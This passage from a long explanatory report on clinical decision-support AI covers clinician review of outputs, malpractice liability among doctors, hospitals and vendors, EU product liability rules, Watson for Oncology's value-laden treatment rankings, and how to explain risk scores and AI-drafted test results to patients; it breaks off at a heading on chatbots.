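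Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand the 31 attributes in their contracts and to demand them again each time a vendor updates a model. A large health system with its own AI committee can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have neither the bargaining power nor anyone to read the information it receives.

### What would count as a real review

A clinician can check a recommendation in several ways, each of which requires different information. If the tool applies a published guideline, she can compare the guideline with her patient's results and repeat the reasoning. If it uses a statistical model with hundreds of inputs, she can't repeat the calculation, but she can check that the inputs are right and that her patient resembles those in the training data. She can also assess the patient herself before she looks at the output, which requires no information about the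 software.

The Cures Act's phrase "independently review the basis" fits the guideline tool best. For a statistical model, the disclosures that the FDA recommends mostly help a clinician decide whether the tool suits her patient. If a validation study shows that a model is right 90% of the time, she still doesn't know whether its output for this patient is wrong. The patient-specific facts may help more, for instance by showing that the model had no lactate result.

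A demanding but practical standard would be that clinicians override wrong outputs much more often than right ones. A vendor could show a group of clinicians 100 right outputs and 100 wrong ones, all with the full disclosures. If they overrode 10 of the right outputs and 12 of the wrong ones, the disclosures would not have enabled a useful review. If they overrode 5 of the right outputs and 60 of the wrong ones, they would have reviewed the outputs usefully, and the vendor could test a second group without the disclosures to see whether the disclosures were responsible. The FDA suggests that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether they meet the fourth criterion, but it does not specify such a test or set a pass mark.

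The evidence gives little reason to assume that vendors would pass. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and planted errors still misled many of them, so a lack of urgency does not guarantee a good check. In the other experiment, heat maps did little to help clinicians reject a biased model. Neither experiment tested the disclosures that the FDA recommends, so the fourth criterion may work better than these results suggest.

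ONC's observation that clinicians rarely opened the source attributes is more direct evidence, since a disclosure can't improve a decision if nobody opens it. But the information may still have been useful. Most source attributes describe the tool in general, so a doctor might read them once and not open them again until the model changed. Counting how many doctors had ever read them would be more informative than counting how often they opened them during care.

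Records of what people do with outputs are better evidence than records of what vendors disclosed. In a Medicare pilot programme, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and clinician review raised this to 84%, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. These were insurance decisions rather than advice to a treating doctor, and the figures don't show who was right, but the reviewers were clearly not just accepting the AI's answers. Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals keep similar records of overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review takes.

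### The case for a lighter rule

Even if clinicians review recommendations imperfectly, a lighter rule may be better for patients than regulating every tool as a device. Doctors have long used textbooks, guidelines and paper risk scores that no device regulator has checked. Software that warns of a known drug interaction applies the same knowledge and makes the doctor less likely to forget it. If every such warning needed clearance, vendors would offer fewer of them and might update them more slowly when the evidence changed. Some patients would then be harmed in ways an alert could have prevented.

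Device review also does not ensure that clinicians will use a tool well. The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis flag based on a study that did not measure whether doctors responded sensibly or patients lived longer. An advantage of the exemption is that it gives vendors who want to avoid the cost of device regulation a reason to reveal their inputs, data and test results, which vendors of proprietary models have often kept from outsiders.

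These arguments are strongest for tools whose reasoning a clinician can repeat in the time available. They are weaker for a model that gives one answer and can't show how it weighed the evidence, even if its vendor fully describes the training data. For such models, the FDA could make enforcement discretion depend on a test with planted errors, in which the vendor would have to show that clinicians catch mistakes, not only that it intends them to. The test would cost much less than a clinical trial.

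## Who is liable when advice harms a patient

Even when a tool is legal to sell, a patient injured by its advice may seek compensation from the doctor, the hospital or the vendor. Courts have decided very few cases about AI advice, so lawyers mostly reason from older rules on careless professionals and defective products. In the United States, these rules vary by state.

Suppose a woman who weighs 60 kg has ovarian cancer. The usual dose of the cancer drug bevacizumab is 15 mg per kilogram every three weeks, or 900 mg for her. Her hospital's dosing tool recommends 4,500 mg, five times as much. Her doctor prescribes it, and she has serious internal bleeding. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) used a case like this to work out when a doctor would be liable. *AI on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) used it to study how the risk of a lawsuit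 affects doctors' use of AI.

### The doctor

A patient who sues for negligence must prove that the doctor owed her a duty and fell below the standard of care, and that this caused her injury. The standard of care is roughly what a competent doctor in the same specialty would have done with the resources available. In this case, a dose of 900 mg meets the standard and 4,500 mg does not.

Price and colleagues vary three things: whether the tool recommends the usual treatment, whether its advice is right for this patient, and whether the doctor follows it. If he has only the two doses to choose from, there are eight possible results:

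| The tool recommends | Is that right for her? | If the doctor follows the advice | If the doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mg | Yes | No injury | Injury, doctor probably liable |
| 900 mg | No | Injury, doctor probably not liable | No injury |
| 4,500 mg | Yes | No injury | Injury, doctor probably not liable |
| 4,500 mg | No | Injury, doctor probably liable | No injury |

The doctor is liable in only two of the eight cases, those in which he gave the unusual dose and it harmed the patient. The tool's recommendation doesn't affect his liability. If he gives the standard 900 mg, he is probably not liable even when the tool correctly recommended more. Price and colleagues therefore concluded, in a passage quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, that the legally safest use of medical AI is to confirm what a doctor would have done anyway.

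A decision-support tool's advice is sometimes better than usual practice, but following it can increase a doctor's legal risk, which is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance of liability if harm occurs. Suppose a tool recommends a higher dose than usual for a patient. The usual dose harms 20% of similar patients and the higher dose harms 12%, but a harmed patient wins compensation 5% of the time after the usual dose and 10% of the time after the higher one. The higher dose would prevent harm to eight patients in every 100, yet it would raise the doctor's risk of liability from 1% to 1.2%.

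The table also applies only if the dose caused the injury, which the patient would have to prove. Some people bleed on the usual dose too. If 10% bleed at 900 mg and 30% at 4,500 mg, two-thirds of those who bleed at the higher dose would not have bled at the lower one, so the dose more likely than not caused the patient's bleeding. If the rates are 20% and 30%, only one-third would not have bled, and the statistics alone would not be enough to prove causation. In general, the wrong dose has to more than double the risk, although some courts also compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome.

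The standard of care will change if competent doctors start relying on dosing tools. Price and colleagues expected this to help doctors who follow unusual advice "well before" it hurt those who reject it, according to HealthExec. One reason is that US courts often accept a treatment that a respectable minority of doctors would give. Early users of the tool could eventually defend the high dose under this rule, and for years afterwards the same rule could protect doctors who ignored the tool and gave the usual dose. FDA clearance or a professional guideline would help show that a practice was accepted, but expert witnesses would still have to persuade the court.

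Even then, a court would probably expect a doctor to question a fivefold dose, for instance by checking the prescribing information or phoning the pharmacist.

### What mock jurors think

In the United States, a jury often decides whether a doctor acted reasonably. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of about 2,000 American adults one of four versions of the bevacizumab case, with doses of 900 mg and 4,500 mg. The tool was in routine use and had regulatory approval. The patient was harmed in every version, so the versions match the four injuries in the table above. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the doctor's decision, with higher ratings meaning less risk of liability.

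Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added two German samples (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They recruited physicians as well as laypeople because German judges usually rely on court-appointed experts.

| The tool recommends | The doctor | Liable according to Price and colleagues? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
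|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 mg | Follows | No | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| 900 mg | Rejects | Yes | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| 4,500 mg | Follows | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| 4,500 mg | Rejects | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

In 2020, participants rated the doctor who followed the tool to 4,500 mg slightly higher than the one who rejected it, and the later samples showed no clear difference. The legal analysis predicts that jurors would judge the doctor who followed the tool much more harshly. American participants gave weight to both the dose and the tool. In 2020, the tool's support raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose he gave, while giving the usual dose raised it by 0.68. By 2023 these effects had shrunk to 0.42 and 0.29 points, though the two samples may have differed in other ways.

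Tacconelli and colleagues describe following and rejecting the high-dose advice as equivalent, but their test for American participants ruled out only differences larger than about 0.8 points, almost twice the effect of the tool's support in that sample. Participants also gave ratings rather than verdicts, and none heard an expert explain why giving five times the usual dose was reckless, or why it was sensible for this patient. The results are good evidence that a tool's advice can partly excuse a doctor in a juror's eyes, but they do not show how often the doctor would win in court.

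Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in *NEJM AI* by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which more than 1,300 mock jurors read about two radiologists who had each missed an abnormality. In the case of a missed brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI. The share was 50% when AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when AI had found it.

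When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Hospitals therefore have a legal as well as a medical reason to measure their tools' error rates on their own patients.

Whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result also matters. In a 2026 follow-up with 282 participants, the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care if she read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% if she had also read it beforehand, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The MASAI radiologists' habit of looking at a mammogram before turning on the AI's marks might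 therefore protect them in court. But a second reading takes time, and a hurried one would look the same in the record as a careful one.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warned that radiologists now have reason not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". A radiologist can protect herself by ordering another scan whenever the software flags something. If nine flags in ten are false, nine patients will have an unnecessary scan for every one who needs it.

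### The hospital

The hospital may have to pay for the doctor's negligence or for its own. An employer is generally liable for what its employees do at work. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, but a hospital can still be liable if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient reasonably relied on that.

The hospital's own negligence may be easier to show in this case. It may have bought the dosing tool without testing it on past patients' records, or switched off a limit that would have blocked a 4,500 mg order. US courts already require hospitals to check doctors' competence before letting them practise, and periodically afterwards. A patient's lawyer could argue for a similar duty to check software, but courts would compare the hospital's checks with those of other hospitals, which have no settled practice yet.

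In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants, the New Mexico Court of Appeals considered whether a hospital must investigate the products its doctors use. The court left the question open but thought such a duty would be unwise if it were expensive and duplicated the FDA's work. That reasoning is weaker for software exempt from FDA review, because there is no federal review to duplicate.

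Hospitals have also faced claims over how they maintain and set up software. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, describe one hospital accused of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. In another case, someone made a mistake while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine. Bringing that claim did not require a theory of how AI works, because a person made the error.

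### The vendor

A patient can sue the vendor for negligence or under product liability. Strict product liability does not require proof of carelessness, but she must still show that the product was defective. A dosing tool's design might be defective if its developers trained it on too few patients like her, and its warnings might be inadequate if the vendor did not disclose this.

American courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product, partly because decision-support software only advises a doctor, who then decides. In most states, the patient must also show that a reasonable, safer design existed. That is hard without access to the model, and a single wrong dose does not prove the design was defective.

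Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and examined 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI and other software, including software outside medicine. Patients often lost when they could show that software had made an error but not how or why. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, by contrast, the patient's side identified a specific fault, and the court upheld the claim. A drug-management program's screen had misled physicians into thinking they had scheduled medication when they had not.

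The case closest to a mistaken recommendation is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023). Heart-screening software gave a "normal" result for a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The physicians followed it, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial, on the allegation that they should have questioned the output or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence gave physicians the final decision.

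*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 article by Sokol reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Because these are claims rather than judgments, they do not yet show how English courts will divide the blame.

A vendor might also use the learned-intermediary doctrine, which US courts developed mainly for prescription drugs. Under this rule, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor does not have to warn the patient. If the dosing tool's vendor told doctors that it had not tested doses above 20 mg/kg, it could argue that the doctor was responsible for telling the patient. The rule would not help if the warning was vague, and it is not a defense to a claim that the design was defective.

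FDA clearance usually gives a vendor little protection from claims under state law. Federal law prevents states from imposing safety requirements on a medical device that differ from the FDA's. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this blocks most injury claims over devices with full premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness. But in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that the FDA cleared only as substantially equivalent to an older one. Most AI devices, including Bayesian Health's sepsis flag, reached the market this way. The federal restriction doesn't apply to software that isn't legally a medical device.

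### Contracts between vendor and hospital

A licence can shift the cost of an injury from one party to another in advance. If a jury ordered the hospital to pay the woman $2 million, but the licence capped the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $100,000, the hospital and its insurer would bear at least $1.9 million, even if the error lay entirely in the model. Such a contract normally determines only who reimburses whom. In *Sampson*, however, the licence also helped defeat the claim against the developer, although the patient had presumably never seen it.

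Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. The vendor would cover losses from errors in the model's output, and the hospital those from poor deployment or misuse. They also suggest requiring vendors to carry minimum insurance, since a company with no money can't honor an indemnity. In 2024 they thought hospitals could insist on such terms because many developers were competing for contracts, though small hospitals may have less bargaining power.

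Some vendors accept the risk voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics carries malpractice insurance for its software that detects diabetic eye disease and assumes liability for injuries the system causes. By doing so, the company also signals to buyers that it expects few errors.

### The new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, settling a question that American courts have struggled with. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products, including psychological injury, regardless of fault, as the law firm Covington (2025) explains. The directive covers products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so a patient's rights may depend on when the vendor released the version her doctor used.

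The patient still has to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the vendor refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The vendor can then try to rebut the presumption. It cannot use a licence to exclude its liability to her.

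A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a wrong recommendation would not automatically be a defect. A dosing tool that is right far more often than doctors might meet this standard despite an occasional bad error. Recommending five times the usual dose without warning would be much harder to defend.

The EU Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. In January 2026, HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026) found uneven progress across France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Mondaq reports that Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 and sent it to parliament. If a country misses the deadline, its patients cannot simply enforce the directive against a private vendor, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

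The directive does not cover a doctor who uses a sound tool carelessly, or a hospital that configures it badly. Those claims depend on fault and national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people prove fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (October 2026), Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. Lawmakers have since split over whether to bring liability rules back.

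*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison fits the product directive better than the withdrawn one, because an exploding charger is a defective product, whereas the withdrawn directive would mainly have helped patients who had to prove that someone was at fault.

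### The duty to look for discrimination

American hospitals have a further duty if a tool might treat some groups of patients worse than others. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this to "patient care decision support tools", which include even paper triage flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

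Since 1 May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate. Many dosing tools would count, because they use age and sex to estimate how well the kidneys clear a drug. But a tool can work badly for Black patients without using race as an input, for example if its developers trained it mostly on white patients. The general ban on discrimination still applies to that tool, but hospitals are less likely to find it through the required search.

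The rule's duty concerning decision-support tools is still in force. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* reports that a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, and that the government announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them. It is much less certain how actively the government will enforce the duty on decision-support tools. The American College of Radiology pointed to changing policy priorities, a reorganised department and the removal of online guidance.

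### Who should bear the blame

In the dosing case, the doctor could lose a lawsuit for following the tool, but mock jurors judge him more harshly if he departs from it and the patient is harmed. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator takes the blame for an accident they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

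The doctor fits this description in several ways. He did not choose the tool, set its limits or see its training data, and the hospital may have required him to consult it. The Pakistani trial suggests that even trained physicians often miss a model's errors. A US vendor can also avoid device regulation by enabling clinicians to review the basis for its advice. If a patient sues, the vendor can then point to the clinician's failure to review it.

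One argument for holding doctors responsible is that it protects patients. The doctor is the last person who can stop a harmful dose, and he may be the only one who has met the patient and read her whole record. If following the tool's advice fully excused him, he would have less reason to question it. His responsibility also gives the patient someone who must answer for her care, instead of several companies blaming one another. In focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, participants generally agreed that final responsibility was theirs even when they used AI (Medical Economics, 2025).

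The argument for holding doctors liable is convincing when a tool recommends a 4,500 mg dose, which a doctor can compare with the standard dose in a minute. It is much less convincing when the tool weighs hundreds of inputs and recommends 1,000 mg instead of 900 mg. The doctor could not find an error in that calculation however carefully he looked, so the threat of a lawsuit can only make him ignore the tool or follow it without knowing whether it is right. Only the vendor can correct the model, and it has less reason to do so if the doctor's insurer pays for the mistakes.

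Under a fair rule, a doctor's liability would therefore depend on what they could have discovered in the time available. Sokol recommends that clinicians have, and record, a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation other than the fact that the system produced it. A note such as "Pharmacist confirmed dose against trial protocol" would protect the patient and the doctor. But if hospitals demand such a note for every routine output, doctors will soon write the same sentence each time.

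### Ways to share the cost

Several arrangements could spread the cost differently. They differ mainly in what the injured woman would have to prove.

| Arrangement | What she must prove | Who pays first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused her injury | Doctor, hospital or vendor | She gets nothing if everyone was careful |
| Strict liability for the vendor | A defect that caused her injury | Vendor | A wrong dose may not prove a defect |
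| Hospital liability for all errors involving its tools | That the error caused her injury | Hospital | Hospitals may avoid useful tools |
| No-fault fund | That the treatment injured her | A fund paid for by levies or taxes | Less pressure to prevent errors |

If the hospital is liable, the patient does not have to work out whether the model, the settings or the doctor went wrong. The hospital also chose the tool, can see how often it errs, and could recover money from the vendor under an indemnity. But a hospital might reject a tool that makes patients safer. Suppose 100 patients a year suffer dosing injuries and the hospital pays for 40 of them. If a new tool halves the injuries but makes the hospital pay for all 50, the hospital is worse off even though patients are safer. If the tool cuts injuries to 30 and the hospital pays for them all, both the hospital and its patients gain.

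Price and colleagues mention a no-fault scheme like the one that compensates Americans for vaccine injuries, and *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* supports the idea for injuries involving AI. Such a fund would help most when a careful doctor follows a well-tested tool and the patient is still harmed. It would still have to separate injuries caused by treatment from those caused by the patient's disease. It could keep some pressure on vendors by charging higher levies for tools that lead to more claims, but hospitals would first have to record which tool and version was used in each patient's care.

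## How a recommendation is explained to the patient

IBM's Watson for Oncology, since discontinued, ranked cancer treatments for doctors to discuss with their patients. Choosing between treatments can mean weighing a longer life against months of severe side effects, so patients needed to know how the software ranked the treatments as well as which one came first.

### Watson for Oncology

The software took details such as age, cancer stage and test results from the patient's record, and the doctor checked them and added anything missing. The software then marked each treatment green (recommended), amber (for consideration) or red (not recommended). The doctor could open the supporting research and a list of side effects for each treatment.

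Watson's advice depended heavily on one hospital, although IBM advertised its access to hundreds of journals and textbooks. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that a couple of dozen physicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it. In 2018, STAT obtained internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to the documents, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the cause was that Watson had been trained on a few hypothetical cases and the advice of a few specialists instead of real patients' data. IBM had insisted that the advice relied on real patients' data. According to Healthcare Dive, STAT reported that no patients died because of the bad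 advice.

Published studies were more favourable, but they mostly measured how often Watson agreed with doctors. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* summarises several of them. In India, Watson agreed with a hospital's cancer specialists in 93% of breast cancer cases and 81% of colon cancer cases. In Thailand, agreement on past cases ranged from 56% for cervical cancer to 94% for rectal cancer. In a Chinese study, cost was the main reason for disagreement.

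Agreement between a system and specialists is weak evidence that the system's advice is good. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies of 2,463 patients and counted a match if the specialists' choice was in either the green ("recommended") or the amber ("for consideration") group, which is easier to achieve than a match with the top-ranked treatment. Software trained by specialists will also tend to agree with other specialists, even when both favour harsher treatment than the patient would choose.

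In 2022, IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics assets of its health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. It did so to focus on cloud and AI, according to Citeline's *IBM Divests Watson Health Assets To Focus On Cloud And AI Businesses*. This commercial decision does not show how good Watson's cancer advice was by the end.

### The values behind a ranking

Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist, argued in 2019 that Watson's rankings could be wrong for some patients even if every fact in its database were correct. Watson ranked treatments for every patient by disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning. This method puts survival first, although some patients would accept a shorter life to avoid severe side effects. Nothing in the software drew doctors' or patients' attention to that assumption.

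An invented example shows how much the assumption matters. Treatment A gives a woman 24 months before her cancer returns, with severe side effects for eight of them. Treatment B gives her 20 months, with severe side effects for one. Let *w* be the value she places on a month with severe side effects, where a good month counts as 1:

**A = 16 + 8*w***

**B = 19 + *w***

Treatment A is better for the patient only if *w*, the value she gives a month with severe side effects relative to a good month, is more than 3/7 (about 0.43). If *w* is 1/4, A scores 18 and B scores 19.25. Ranking the treatments by disease-free survival sets *w* at 1 for every patient, so A always comes first.

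McDougall argued that it is too late to discuss the patient's wishes once the doctor and patient have seen the list, because the patient can then only react to a ranking based on someone else's priorities. She wanted "value-flexible" tools, which would collect the patient's priorities and rank the treatments accordingly. Such a tool could also prompt a conversation about these priorities, which many doctors now skip.

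*Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) discusses McDougall's argument and a reply by the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci. He objected that she had confused evidence-based advice with the decision itself and overlooked how machine learning could make treatment more personal. He is right that a ranking doesn't make the decision, but it is more than evidence, because ranking treatments requires a view about what counts as better. An unranked table showing survival and side effects for each treatment would come closer to the neutral advice he describes.

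*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* doubts that hospitals could remove the problem by limiting software to medical facts and leaving the ranking to people. Whoever set the 5% cut-off for "low risk" in the chest-pain tool described earlier had to judge how many missed heart attacks were acceptable, even though the label seems to report only a fact.

Value-flexible tools depend on answers that patients may find hard to give. Few patients could say whether their *w* is 0.3 or 0.5, particularly in the week of a cancer diagnosis, and a woman who has never had chemotherapy may misjudge how she would cope with it. A tool could instead show her the point at which the ranking changes and ask which side of it her preferences fall on. It should also let her answer again later, since her priorities may change during treatment.

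Debrabander and Mertes propose measuring value-congruence, or how well a choice matches what the patient cares about. The measure comes from research on patient decision aids, which are leaflets or programs that help people choose between treatments. A hospital could ask patients about their priorities before the consultation, randomly assign some of them to doctors who use the ranking, and compare how often each group's treatments match those priorities. Such a trial would test McDougall's concern much more directly than the studies of agreement did.

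### From the model to the patient

A patient can judge a recommendation against her own priorities only if she is told enough of the reasoning behind it. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, point out that the explanation she receives is often "doubly simplified". An explanation method first reduces the model's calculation to a few factors or a coloured map, and the clinician then simplifies this further into terms she thinks the patient will understand. Ploug and Holm assume that the clinician understands the explanation, but admit that this is often questionable.

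Suppose a 74-year-old man is due for a hip replacement. A tool estimates his risk of kidney injury in the week after the operation, and the doctor's screen shows "risk score 0.12, main factors age and creatinine". Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood.

| Stage | What remains | What may have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A calculation from 200 entries in the record | Anything that nobody recorded |
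| Screen | "0.12, age and creatinine" | The other 198 entries, missing data and the uncertainty |
| Doctor's understanding | "Kidney risk is a bit high" | The number, and what it predicts |
| Words to the patient | "We'll keep an eye on your kidneys" | The risk, the software and the possibility of waiting |

The last sentence is true and kind, but the patient cannot tell from it that he has a decision to make.

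To give him a better explanation, the doctor needs some information that is not on her screen. A score of 0.12 means a 12% risk only if the tool is *calibrated*, meaning that about 12% of patients with that score go on to have the injury. Suppose the hospital has checked 500 past patients with scores close to 0.12 and found that 60 of them did. That supports a figure of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 15%. The doctor also knows that the average risk for this operation at her hospital is 5%. She could then tell him:

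> "Before this operation we use a computer program to estimate the risk to your kidneys. Out of 100 people with a score like yours, about 12 have a kidney injury in the week afterwards and 88 don't. Across everyone who has this operation, it's about 5 in 100. The 12 is an estimate and could be nearer 9 or 15. Most of these injuries are mild and get better, but a few people need dialysis. Your score is higher mainly because of your age and a blood test that suggests your kidneys aren't clearing waste as well as usual. But you had a stomach bug when we took that blood, and the program doesn't take that into account. I think your real risk may be lower, so I'd like to repeat the test before we decide. If it's still high, we could go ahead and watch your kidneys closely, or wait a few weeks, which would mean more time in pain. You could also decide not to have the operation. How hard would it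 be for you to wait?"

The doctor uses natural frequencies, which are counts of people out of a group, because "12 out of 100 people" is easier to picture than "0.12". She gives both the 12 and the 88, since either number alone could make the risk seem larger or smaller. She also gives the average, 5 in 100, so he can see that his estimate is high. If she had said only that his risk was "more than double" the average, he would not have known whether the average was 5 in 100 or 5 in 10,000.

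She avoids calling the two factors causes, since a raised creatinine level is usually only a sign that the kidneys are working poorly. She also doesn't promise that waiting would lower his risk from 12 in 100 to a specific figure, because the score predicts what happens to similar patients under usual care. She would need other evidence to know how much a delay would help.

The most useful part of her explanation is the stomach bug, which didn't come from the software. By mentioning it, she tells the patient what she thinks and why, and invites him to correct her. He might reply that he has also been taking ibuprofen every day, which can harm the kidneys and which nobody had recorded.

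This explanation takes about a minute, and the discussion afterwards takes longer. A doctor could not do this for every score calculated in the background. It is worth the time when the output could change what the patient chooses, as it could here.

### What patients want to know in the consultation

A patient may ask a question that no explanation of the software would answer. Ploug and Holm give the example of a patient who asks why a scan needed contrast dye. A professional might answer that the dye reflects sound waves and shows where blood is flowing, but the patient may have wanted to know whether the doctors suspected cancer, or whether the dye had side effects.

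Many patients will probably accept a diagnosis without asking about AI at all. Those who do ask may have one of three concerns. Some want to know how certain the diagnosis is before making a serious decision. Others are surprised by it, perhaps because a neighbour with the same symptoms had a different diagnosis, and need to hear why the neighbour's diagnosis doesn't fit their case. A third group suspects that something is wrong with the process and may ask who built the tool, who profits from it or whether it is racially biased. A list of the factors behind a score partly addresses the first concern but does almost nothing to address the third.

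Ploug and Holm reached this list by analysing what an explanation is, not by asking patients. *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* reports an interview study in which patients wanted both the raw data and clear summaries of how a tool produced its result, even if they couldn't follow every technical detail. One caregiver said, "You've got to show me how and why you came up with this." People who agree to an interview about AI may be more curious than most patients, so the study doesn't show how many patients want this much detail.

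The patient can ask such questions only if he knows that software was involved, and the clinician may have a reason not to mention it. Reis and colleagues (2025) showed American adults advertisements for a fictional family doctor. Some said that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, and others did not mention AI. People who read about AI rated the doctor as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic, and were less willing to make an appointment. This happened even when the doctor used AI only for administration.

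The differences were fairly small, and an advertisement is a poor model of a consultation. The participants had never met the doctor, and the advertisement did not explain how she checked the software or why it might help them. The experiment did not test an explanation like "the program has no information about your stomach bug, so I want to repeat the test", from which a patient learns about the AI and also sees the doctor's judgement.

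Still, if the effect carries over to real clinics, a doctor who tells patients about using AI could lose them to one who uses the same tool and says nothing. That makes it risky to leave disclosure to each doctor. But the effect is a poor reason to stay silent, because patients who trust a doctor only because they don't know about the software could lose that trust when they find out.

### Test results on the patient portal

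Many patients now read their test results in an online portal before they speak to a doctor, because US rules require hospitals to release results as soon as they are ready. These patients may see only numbers, with no interpretation. *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* (Armitage, 2025) describes a tool built by Stanford Health Care that drafts an explanation in plain language. The tool uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and a physician reviews each draft and edits it if necessary before sending it.

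Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, surveyed clinicians in a pilot from January to March 2025. Of the 244 who had used the AI drafting tool at least once, 93 replied. Among them, 72% said it led to better explanations, and 42% felt motivated to send comments to patients more often. The median estimate was 1.1 minutes saved per result, but estimates ranged from five minutes saved to more than three minutes lost.

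These figures may be too favourable, because clinicians who had given up on the tool had less reason to reply. If none of the clinicians who did not reply thought the explanations were better, the share would fall from 72% to 27%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients' questions and nearly always edited the ones they did use. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt their workload had fallen.

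The clinicians at Stanford complained most about accuracy. Of 16 written comments on the subject, 13 were negative, and some clinicians reported that drafts skipped or incorrectly explained certain laboratory results. An omission is particularly easy to approve by mistake. If a draft correctly explains nine normal results and leaves out an abnormal tenth, every sentence the physician reads is true. She will notice the omission only if she compares the draft with the full list of results, which takes some of the time the tool was meant to save.

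The patient has the same list of results, however, and may notice that the message doesn't mention the one marked "high". He can then write back and ask about it. One clinician used the tool less because patients who received its drafts sent more questions. These questions add to the clinician's work, but some may reveal mistakes.

With a drafted message, the patient can receive the full written explanation and reread it, which avoids one of the losses between model and patient. But the message may leave out the doctor's own view. The man with the raised creatinine could receive a clear and accurate paragraph about kidney function that doesn't mention his stomach bug. Clinicians in the pilot asked for drafts that drew on recent visit notes, which would help if someone had recorded the illness.

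Shah and colleagues did not survey patients, so their study can't show whether patients understood the messages better or felt less anxious. Neither they nor Armitage describes telling patients that a model had written the first draft. A patient who believes his doctor wrote every word may reasonably assume that she thought about each result, when she may have spent a few seconds approving the text.

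### When the patient uses a chatbot

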